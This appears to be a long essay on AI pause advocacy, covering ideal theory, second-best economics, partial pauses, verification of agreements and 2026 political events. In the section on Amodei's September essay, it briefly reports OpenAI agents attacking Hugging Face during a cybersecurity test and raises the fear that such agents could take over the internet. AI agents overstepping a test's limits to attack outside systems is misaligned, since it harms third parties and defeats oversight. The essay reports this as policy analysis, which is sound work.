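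Gaus seems right about how much people give up by pursuing distant goals, but his result is about societies in general. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus, 2018), a reply to critics, he says that people will almost certainly face The Choice, between making local improvements and working towards an ideal, wherever the effects of institutions on justice depend on each other. A legislator can't learn from this whether the particular bill in front of her leads away from anything better. Some philosophers have answered that people can very often do both at once, and where they can, they should take the sure gain.

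Not knowing which distant society would be best is also a reason to keep options open. A reform that a later government can reverse is then worth more than an otherwise equally good one that it can't reverse. If a planner could get Reform A with an expiry date, they might not have to choose between A and B.

### Standards that nobody will meet

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, thinks that whether human beings will ever live up to an ideal has no bearing on whether the ideal is correct. People often dismiss ideals as unattainable in this way, with less argument than Gaus gave.

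His example in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) is a man called Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill can't bring himself to stop because he is so selfish, not because he has an illness or phobia. Nobody would conclude that he is therefore allowed to dump his rubbish. Nina and Kim, who have the same excuse, should get the same answer, and so should everyone else even if the whole human race shares it.

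Estlund accepts that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. But he counts a person as able to do something when she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Bill easily meets that condition. Even a good excuse doesn't remove the duty. Someone too frightened of heights to cross a glass bridge and save a life may not deserve blame, but saving the life was still the right thing to do.

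Estlund applied this to an economy devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which taxes leave everyone with the same income, yet everyone works to earn as much as possible before tax. Estlund agrees that a government shouldn't set up the taxes if people would slack off, and he calls any institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. But it may still be true that society ought to set up the taxes *and* work hard, a combined requirement he calls a principle. A forecast that people will slack off can defeat the proposal to set up the taxes without refuting the principle.

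The same distinction separates a conditional assessment from a request. A forecast that other powers won't comply counts against our advocate's request for a halt, but not against her assessment. Estlund's argument doesn't support the request. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020), a summary of his book on the subject, he says he is defending standards of justice and not practical proposals.

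His argument also has less force when the obstacle isn't selfishness. A government that would comply if it could check on its rivals, but can't, isn't much like Bill. Showing that a standard is true also doesn't show that it is useful. In the example of the two reforms, 100 was the best score, but the planner had no use for it.

### Professor Procrastinate

Estlund borrowed part of his argument from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. In their example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. Only his own character stops him from writing it. If he declines, the editor will get an adequate review from someone else. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

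Actualists say he should decline, because they judge each option by what would actually happen if he took it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), both sides agree that he could write the review. Their dispute is over whether the fact that he wouldn't write it affects what he should do.

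The main complaint against possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. If Procrastinate does his supposed duty and accepts, there will be no review, and the example can be changed to make the consequences as terrible as one likes. The philosopher Christopher Woodard added a case without moral stakes. Smith would enjoy a trip, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane even if she bought a ticket. It seems foolish to tell her to buy one. Possibilists can answer that Procrastinate has two duties. He ought to accept and write the review, and *given* that he won't write it, he ought to decline.

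Actualists have a worse problem, because their view lets a person escape a duty by being bad enough. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that, of his options today, he ought to kill the one.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they tried to keep something of the opposing view. They held that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. This looks like a contradiction, because he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer, which is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write. If he did accept and write, he would have no duty to decline, and he would have done everything he ought to do. This answer requires them to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of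 them. Estlund thinks this is no great loss. He points out that steak with steak sauce is good, but that doesn't make it good to have the sauce without the steak.

On their account, what someone ought to do also depends on which options the question covers. He should decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but he should accept and write if the options include everything he might do over the next month. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) takes up this point.

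Other philosophers have looked for a position in between. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen distinguish two kinds of "ought". One is practical and takes a person's failings into account, so it can require her to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later. Securitists think that what a person should do depends on what she can settle today. On their view, Procrastinate should accept if firmly resolving now to write the review would ensure that he writes it, and decline if no resolution he made today would last.

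Recommending a policy that others won't carry through differs from Procrastinate's case because only Procrastinate can spoil his review, whereas other countries can spoil a treaty. Possibilists ask what the best course of action available to one agent is, and a senator can't act for other countries. So if a treaty would fail because foreign governments would cheat, a possibilist has no more reason than an actualist to tell the senator to vote for it.

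Actualists and possibilists disagree when the failure would come from whoever is receiving the advice. Suppose a legislature would ratify a treaty and then refuse to pay for the inspectors, and a treaty without inspectors is worse than none. An actualist tells it not to ratify, while a possibilist thinks it ought to ratify and pay. They also disagree over advice to all the world's governments at once, since those governments could sign and comply even if they won't. Securitists would look for a way to remove the temptation not to pay, for instance by putting the inspectors' budget in the same act as the ratification.

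A possibilist may not want to say what she thinks the legislature ought to do. Fred Feldman, who defends possibilism, imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told and who must turn right to save hundreds of lives. He ought to turn right, but you should tell him to turn left. By the same reasoning, you should tell Procrastinate to decline even if you believe he ought to accept. That is awkward for an advocate who owes a senator her honest opinion. She can avoid the problem by telling him both what he ought to do and what he should do if he won't do that: "Ratify this and pay for the inspectors. If you aren't going to pay for them, don't ratify it." Both Jackson and Pargetter and a possibilist could agree with that advice.

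### A bill that makes a pause harder

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require AI companies to meet strict security standards. In return, Congress would promise not to restrict their training runs for ten years. Our advocate puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with no new policy and 17% with the bill. She thinks a global pause a few years from now would cut the risk to 8%, but the bill would rule that out.

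If the chance of getting the pause without the bill is *q*, the risk without the bill is 20 − 12*q* per cent. She should oppose the bill only if *q* is above 25%. If the bill would halve the chance of a pause instead of ruling it out, the threshold rises to 40%.

All these numbers are invented, and *q* would be the hardest to estimate. She has to know that the pause is much better than the bill and that the bill would hinder it, but she doesn't have to know whether the pause is the best policy of all. If she had compared the bill only with doing nothing, she would have supported it whatever the value of *q*, and she wouldn't have thought to ask the senator to shorten the promise from ten years to two.

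## Whether part of a pause is better than none

If our advocate asks for a worldwide halt, she may get a law that enacts only part of it. Congress might ban the largest training runs in the United States and do nothing about chips, algorithms or other countries. To judge whether raising the subject was wise, she has to know whether that law would be better than no law. Economists have known since the 1950s that enacting part of a good policy can be worse than enacting none of it.

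### The second-best result

Suppose a town has one paint factory. Each tin costs $2 to make and does $3 of damage to the river, which the factory doesn't have to pay for. If the price is *p* dollars, the townspeople buy (10 − *p*) thousand tins. The factory has no competitors, so it charges $6, the most profitable price, and sells 4,000 tins.

Two things are wrong here. The lack of competition keeps output too low, while free pollution pushes it too high. Because the two faults partly cancel out, correcting only one of them can do harm. The net benefit below is what the paint is worth to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river:

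| What the town does | Tins sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| Brings in competitors | 8,000 | $8,000 |
| Taxes the pollution at $3 a tin | 2,500 | about $9,400 |
| Does both | 5,000 | $12,500 |

Each reform belongs to the best policy, yet either one alone leaves the town worse off than doing nothing.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may raise welfare or lower it. A reformer therefore can't assume that each part of an ideal is worth having by itself.

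In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey explained that he and Lancaster meant their result as a warning against using the rules for a perfect economy to guide changes made one at a time. They didn't mean that governments should do nothing until they have worked out the best policy overall. If he had believed that, Lipsey wrote, he would never have given policy advice to anyone.

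He did think that an official who can't tell which way to make a small change should leave things alone, because under the usual assumptions a step in the wrong direction does more harm than a step in the right direction does good. But he didn't apply this to large jumps, since nobody can average their effects without knowing more about where they lead. Halting the biggest AI training runs in one country would be a large jump. The theorem doesn't show whether that would help, so finding out requires working out what the missing parts of the pause would have done.

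### What happens when a part is missing

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried that campaigning for a worldwide halt might produce only a partial pause. It might cover only some countries or only training runs, or its rules might be so loose that compliance was voluntary in practice. With rules that loose, careful people would leave AI development while careless ones carried on, and safety work would fall further behind. The same could happen if governments passed no rules or restricted the wrong thing, such as releasing models instead of training them.

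He worried about how a temporary ban on training runs might end if it didn't also restrict chips and algorithms. Developers might build stronger models that the law didn't cover, or governments might accept safeguards that looked good but weren't enough. People might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. AI could then advance much faster than if there had been no ban, and in a more intense international race.

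Belrose noted in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year ban and 256 times as much after a twenty-year ban. Developers could start using all the extra computing power at once, a problem known as compute overhang. Governments could reduce the shock by lifting the ban gradually, but Belrose expected them to hurry because countries outside the ban would be catching up.

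Better algorithms would also weaken the ban while it lasted. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. At that rate, after three years a training run just under a fixed legal limit would match one that used 216 times as much computing power at the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for matching the ability of earlier models. Such rapid progress during the ban would leave less to arrive suddenly when it ended, but the ban would also gain less time.

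These estimates come from a period when companies were using much more computing power every year, and algorithms might improve more slowly without that growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how spending on computing power helps researchers find better algorithms. They measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and in their model this progress slows in proportion to any slowdown in the growth of computing power. The model rules out AI systems speeding up AI research so much that it no longer needs more chips. If they are right, limiting chips would also slow improvements in algorithms. A ban on large training runs would slow those improvements less, because companies could use the same chips for experiments.

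This fits Christiano's doubts about a Western halt without chip limits. One measure he suggested in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* was to limit how fast the computing power used for the biggest models grew. This would give society more time to adapt and reduce the risk of surprises. Developers would keep building slightly larger models under such a limit, so less would change when it ended than when a halt ended.

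Belrose was more worried about what would happen abroad. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join companies in countries that hadn't paused, and other governments to try to get ahead. She also expected some companies in the pausing countries to secretly use computers overseas. One critic objected that nobody wanted a temporary pause in a few countries. He wanted national rules as a stop-gap until governments could agree on international ones. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee a global agreement. Her critic still had to say whether the pause would be worse than nothing if no agreement followed. She was right to press him on this, because they were disagreeing about what a partial pause would do without a global agreement.

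Some partial pauses avoid most of these problems by being short. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. This pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. Another option was a brief agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom thought extra time would be most useful once developers could build a dangerous system but before they had fully deployed it, because they could then test the system itself. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

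His analysis considers only the interests of people alive now, which favours moving quickly because many of them might die of old age during a long delay. But the point about timing doesn't depend on that restriction. The main practical difficulty is that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so none has much of a lead to use up by pausing.

### A national moratorium as a signal

Karnofsky was willing to judge two simple cases. In one, Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, with broad public support, and intends the ban to last until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries showed no sign of joining, and the law did nothing about chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models.

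In the other case, a president halts large training runs with executive orders that the next party in power will probably cancel. Enforcement is patchy, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Karnofsky thought this would be bad but called that judgement a guess, and he had very little confidence in his judgement of the first case.

The two bans leave out almost the same things, so his verdicts can't depend on how many parts are missing. He favoured the law because it would send a strong signal to other countries that the danger was serious and urgent. He hoped this would lead to better enforcement at home and abroad, and to more work on protective measures. How long people expect the ban to last probably matters too. A company that expects a ban to end in two years can buy chips and wait, but one that expects it to last until somebody demonstrates safety has a reason to pay for safety research.

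Nuclear testing offers a partial precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and in 1963 they signed one that banned all tests except those underground. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes the treaty as codifying the moratorium. But the moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded, and the United States soon followed. The episode suggests that an informal halt can help bring about a treaty, but can also end in a burst of the activity it was meant to stop. It is weaker evidence for an American moratorium on AI, because the three countries stopped at about the same time, so none of them had to go first alone.

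*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* makes the same argument about a single company, claiming that critics of a lone pause ignore its effect on governments. The essay points to the reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, after which the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. This shows that a company's actions can get a government's attention, but an institute is much easier to agree to than a halt.

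Karnofsky's hopes for an American law are compatible with his later warning that a company stopping alone would seem to be crying wolf. A law with public support would show that a large country, not just one company, had accepted the argument. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, he still allowed that stopping alone to sound the alarm might be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time.

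### The treaty

Leicht expected Congress to pass a domestic moratorium and put off the treaty, which he considered the one essential part of a pause. He argued that if the United States stopped alone, the chips, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere. The new developers would have learned from the backlash, and democracies would have lost most of their control over them.

A single country that refused to join the pause could become a haven for AI companies. It would attract investment, and its leaders might gain votes by defying an unpopular America. Leicht doubted that the United States had enough influence over its allies, or leverage over China, to bring everyone in quickly.

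Supporters of a negotiated pause often feel that critics are attacking a different proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, a supporter keeps explaining that she wants an agreement binding both America and China, and her opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead if America stops alone. The satire is a fair criticism of people who misstate the proposal, but it doesn't answer Leicht, who knows that supporters want a treaty and predicts that Congress will give them something else.

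*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply published in April 2026, disputes that prediction. Its author expects American national security officials to oppose the United States stopping alone, and the president either to veto the ban or to negotiate an international one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) offers some support for the first expectation, reporting that American policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead.

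Leicht answered that it would be odd for the officials to be able to hold back a popular law for months or years of negotiation but be unable or unwilling to kill it. He also doubted that a movement strong enough to win over 60 senators would fail to win over the president.

The reply similarly objected that Leicht's own fear requires people worried about extinction to be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to shape it. Leicht thought this combination quite likely, because helping a movement grow is easier than getting it to adopt a politically difficult demand like a treaty. Leicht's argument is stronger, because politicians often drop the hard parts of a bill to get the rest passed, whereas the rescue by security officials needs several things to go right.

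The data-centre bill of March 2026 is some evidence against Leicht, because it would also ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections. He replied that the ban wouldn't deal with chips already abroad or with supply chains that moved. A first draft is also better evidence of what its sponsors want than of what a majority would pass.

A deeper disagreement is whether an American halt would be bad at all. According to the reply, some people who fear extinction would gladly take the delay from a ban on data centres even without the other parts of a pause. The author also thought compute overhang mattered little, because AI progress would speed up far more once AI systems replaced human researchers. If so, a ban that lets companies keep automating research leaves out the most important part.

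### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose our advocate puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with no new policy, 17% with modest regulation, 5% with a full global pause that starts soon, and 25% with a partial pause. If she campaigns for regulation, she has a 40% chance of getting it. If she campaigns for a pause, she has a 5% chance of a full one, a 25% chance of a partial one and a 70% chance of nothing.

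Campaigning for regulation gives an expected risk of 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 20 = 18.8%. Campaigning for a pause gives 0.05 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.7 × 20 = 20.5%, which is worse than the 20% risk from not campaigning at all. A full pause would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points and a partial pause would increase it by only five, but she is five times as likely to get the partial pause.

Now suppose she is wrong about the partial pause and it would cut the risk from 20% to 12%. The pause campaign then leaves an overall risk of 17.25% and becomes the better choice. The two campaigns are equally good if a partial pause would cut the risk to 18.2%. So if it would only cut the risk to 19%, she should still campaign for regulation.

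She could also campaign for regulation and merely state the ideal. Each percentage point that her statement adds to the chance of a full pause, at the expense of no policy, lowers the risk by 0.15 points. Each point it takes off the chance of regulation raises the risk by 0.03. One extra point of chance of a full pause therefore makes up for five lost points on regulation. But the statement might also encourage a partial pause:

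| What she does | Full pause | Partial pause | Regulation | No policy | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for regulation only | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 18.8% |
| Also states the ideal | 1% | 0% | 35% | 64% | 18.8% |
| Also states the ideal, which makes a partial pause more likely | 1% | 4% | 35% | 60% | 19.0% |

With these numbers, a sentence to the senator changes the risk much less than the choice of campaign does. Whether it helps depends mostly on which kind of pause it makes more likely. Even if it didn't harm the regulation, it would increase the risk if it raised the chance of a partial pause by more than three times as much as the chance of a full one.

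Nobody has measured any of the four risks. Estimates of the danger without new policy vary widely, and Karnofsky's range was 10% to 90%. This uncertainty has less effect on the choice of campaign, which would stay the same if all four risks doubled.

The size of the benefit from a full pause matters more. One commenter thought a strong treaty would cut the risk only from about 60% to 50%, a reduction of one sixth. The same reduction here would lower the risk from 20% to 16.7%, which is hardly better than regulation. Each percentage point added to the chance of a full pause would then offset only about one point lost from the chance of regulation.

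There is evidence about some factors that would determine the effect of a partial pause, such as how quickly algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. But there is hardly any evidence about how other governments would respond to an American halt, and their response could decide whether the figure is 12% or 25%. The chance of passing modest regulation is easier to estimate because legislatures have already voted on several AI bills. No legislature has voted on a worldwide halt, and the chances that a private remark would lead to a full or partial halt are guesses.

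If our advocate thinks an American ban without a treaty would be harmful, she can tell the senator that she would oppose one. If she agrees with Karnofsky that a lasting law would be good but temporary executive orders would not, she can say that instead. He may ignore her, but he can't then cite her support for a worldwide halt as support for whatever part of it he proposes.

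## How well political feasibility can be judged

When comparing the two campaigns, our advocate gave the pause campaign a 5% chance of winning a full global pause, and on that estimate regulation was the better campaign. If she had put the chance at 17%, with a correspondingly lower chance of getting nothing, the pause campaign would have come out slightly ahead. People who know politics well disagree by far more than twelve percentage points about what governments will accept. Some of them publicly changed their minds during 2026, which gives a little evidence about how reliable such judgements are.

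### What makes a policy feasible

Roughly, a policy is feasible if people could bring it about. *Political Feasibility* (2012), by the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, makes this more precise by separating two kinds of limit. Hard limits, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule a policy out. Soft limits, such as public opinion, institutions and cost, only make it less likely, and people can change them. If a policy breaks no hard limit, its feasibility depends on how likely people are to succeed if they try, given the soft limits.

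No law of nature rules out a global pause on training larger AI models. People who call a pause infeasible mean that it would probably fail if governments tried it, but they often estimate how likely it is to happen, which also depends on whether governments try. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States and China seriously negotiate a pause, and a 40% chance that they succeed if they do. The chance of a pause is then 4%. Using the 4% to persuade the two governments not to negotiate is circular, because their reluctance to negotiate is part of why the figure is so low.

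Critics of this definition reply that whatever stops people from trying also makes a policy less feasible. A senator who expects to lose his seat over a bill won't introduce it, and it doesn't help much to know that the bill would pass if he did. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* suggests judging feasibility from the viewpoint of the person deciding what to do. A president can choose to open negotiations, so the relevant figure for him is the 40% chance that they would lead to a pause. Our advocate can't open them herself. If her campaign would raise the chance of negotiations from 10% to 12%, it would raise the chance of a pause from 4% to 4.8%, and she has to decide whether that is worth a year's budget. She could honestly tell a president that a pause is worth attempting while doubting that she should campaign for one.

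### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast that a bill will fail can help make it fail, because donors may give their money to something else and senators may decide not to sponsor it. If the bill then fails, the forecaster appears to have been right.

The same thing can happen between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a country that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a disaster for both countries. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys of AI experts.

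Take two equally advanced rivals, and suppose that losing control would be one and a half times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If coming second is worth nothing and there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the formulas give these values to each country, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1:

| What the country does | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
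|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Races | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to pause AI development, and each does best by doing what the other does. Each should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 30% likely to pause. If a respected analyst tells both governments that the chance is 20% and they believe her, both will race and her forecast will seem right. If she instead tells them it is 40%, both will pause, and that forecast will seem right too.

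In the model, a forecast of what the rival will do affects a country's choice only if losing control is between about three quarters as bad and twice as bad as victory is good. Below that range, each country would race even if its rival were certain to pause, and above it, each would pause whatever its rival did. The model also assumes that the countries choose only once, and two of the researchers behind it work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. But it does show how an American official who confidently says that China will never stop can make a race more likely.

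### Technical obstacles and political ones

Whether inspectors could check a pause is a separate question from whether governments would let them in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) addressed the first, technical question. They assumed that leaders were strongly committed to cooperating and that any cheats would be states with plenty of money and skill. They asked how one country could check where another's AI chips were, whether a known data centre was carrying out a large training run, and whether a model offered for testing was genuine.

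Inspectors could start locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that reported their own location would be less intrusive, but manufacturers would have to protect a secret key inside each one, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart liked the idea of dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text a model writes for its users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Engineers might also attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to monitor its work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years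 and then fit it to existing chips.

They concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, although most of the methods still needed years of research. Both can be true because access for inspectors can often replace technology. A country that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres has less need for chips that report how they are used. If governments neglect the research, they will have to accept more intrusive inspections, which will make an agreement harder to reach.

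Their conclusion is therefore about the chance of success once governments are trying, like the 40% in the earlier example, and doesn't predict that they will try. But the research could also make governments more likely to try, since leaders may be more willing to negotiate if inspectors don't have to enter their military sites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks on AI with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two countries could do this without agreeing to pause anything.

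### Amodei's judgement in January and September

Dario Amodei's assessments offer the best test of a past judgement about feasibility, because he considered whether slowing AI was feasible both before and after the mood in his industry changed. He published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

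Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerged by itself from enough data and computing power. He also thought that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if controls on chip exports gave them a lead, which they could use to be more careful.

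In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

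He had also changed his mind about what a slowdown could achieve. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about dangerous AI from the existing models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Studying those models is one answer to Patel's question, "Pause to do what?"

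Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said none of this meant halting the training of models. In November he proposed turning much of the plan into law, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits were great, and that companies could build it safely. Only the first argument depends on other countries refusing to stop, which helps explain how he could say days later that a truly global, verifiable pause would be worth doing. His other two arguments would still count against such a pause.

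His position changed a lot on slowing AI down and much less on stopping it. Very little had changed in China to justify this, and in both essays he relied on export controls to preserve America's lead. The biggest change was in his view of the danger and of what researchers could do with more time. His earlier judgement that slowing AI was untenable seems to have depended partly on how necessary he thought it was. This is a common problem with judgements of feasibility, because people look harder for a way to do something once they think they have to.

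### More support, but no law

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Their response resembled that of the committee of ten officials once the boldest had spoken. But OpenAI had called racing ahead at all costs absurd three days earlier, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

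Their employees had moved first. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It later passed 1,300 signatures. According to IFP's summary, the letter said that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should build the ability to slow it down. People who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could all sign a request for the ability to do so.

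*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further at the end of November, proposing shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. In January, few people would have expected the head of OpenAI to propose a conditional pause like this before the end of the year.

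Anyone who predicted in January that no pause would become law has been right so far. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, objected that the definitions would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority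 in the next Congress. Amodei also wants to restrict something close to this, so the narrower ban may have a better chance.

The White House remains the biggest obstacle in Washington. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. His adviser David Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Sacks attacked Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but smaller competitors can't. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was not well received outside Anthropic. Rival companies can agree more easily that AI should slow down than on the text of a law.

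China's position is unsettled. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the kind of pause Anthropic has described would need both countries to take part, though the university doesn't speak for the government. Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, has announced that it will invest more than $53 billion in a plan to build superintelligence. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a deal among the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That would be an early test of whether China and the United States will accept even general principles.

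The companies' own actions have also been modest. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might follow once AI began rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would delay them by at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between about a year and a year and a half. Amodei thinks a delay in that longer range could make a large difference, and the voluntary waits fall far below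 it.

Events in 2026 showed that far more people were willing to try to slow AI than the January essay suggested, but gave almost no evidence about whether they would succeed.

### What changed people's minds

Amodei credited new capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face, and the timing supports him. In July, Fortune reported that the attack seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies, and it linked that alarm to the staff letter, which appeared the same month.

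Advocates had an influence too. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) attributes the new interest in reform to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it. Amodei also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff letter. The most likely explanation is that events convinced company leaders that they had a problem, and advocates gave them something to ask for. Campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023 without persuading Amodei, who says he still thinks they were wrong then.

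Business motives may also have played a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company benefits from rules that keep competitors in their current positions. Anthropic's support makes a slowdown more feasible whatever the motive, but our advocate should be less confident that this support would last if the company fell behind.

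She can't plan an incident or a scientific advance, so she can't predict precisely when the soft limits will move, but she can have a proposal ready for when they do.

### Polls and votes

The American public seems to have favoured caution well before company leaders did. According to Roussel and colleagues, about 60% of people polled in 2023 supported the call for a six-month pause. In polling published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

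These figures don't show that support rose by four points, because the questions were about different policies. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 64%, but that poll dates from May 2023. It found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which a person can believe without wanting to ban anything.

The condition in the 2025 question also lets people who would disagree about a bill agree with the statement. Someone who expects companies to demonstrate safety next year and someone who thinks they never will can both agree that companies should wait until they do. The statement leaves out China, limits on chips and the cost to people's pensions if technology shares fall, all of which a senator would hear about before a vote.

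Gun control shows how large the gap between polls and votes can be. In 2013 polls found that around nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales. That year the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a measure to expand the checks, but it needed 60 votes to pass. Opponents of gun control were better organised and more likely to choose a candidate on that issue alone, so senators had more to fear from them. Support can also shrink when voters decide the question directly. In 2016 Maine voters rejected expanded background checks by about 52% to 48%, after a campaign in which they heard the arguments against them.

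A global pause would probably lose more support than background checks did, because it is less familiar and would affect a much larger industry. The polls still suggest that a senator wouldn't shock most of his voters by discussing a pause, so the idea may be nearer the Overton window than he assumes. But our advocate can't tell from them whether he would vote for one.

### What waiting may cost

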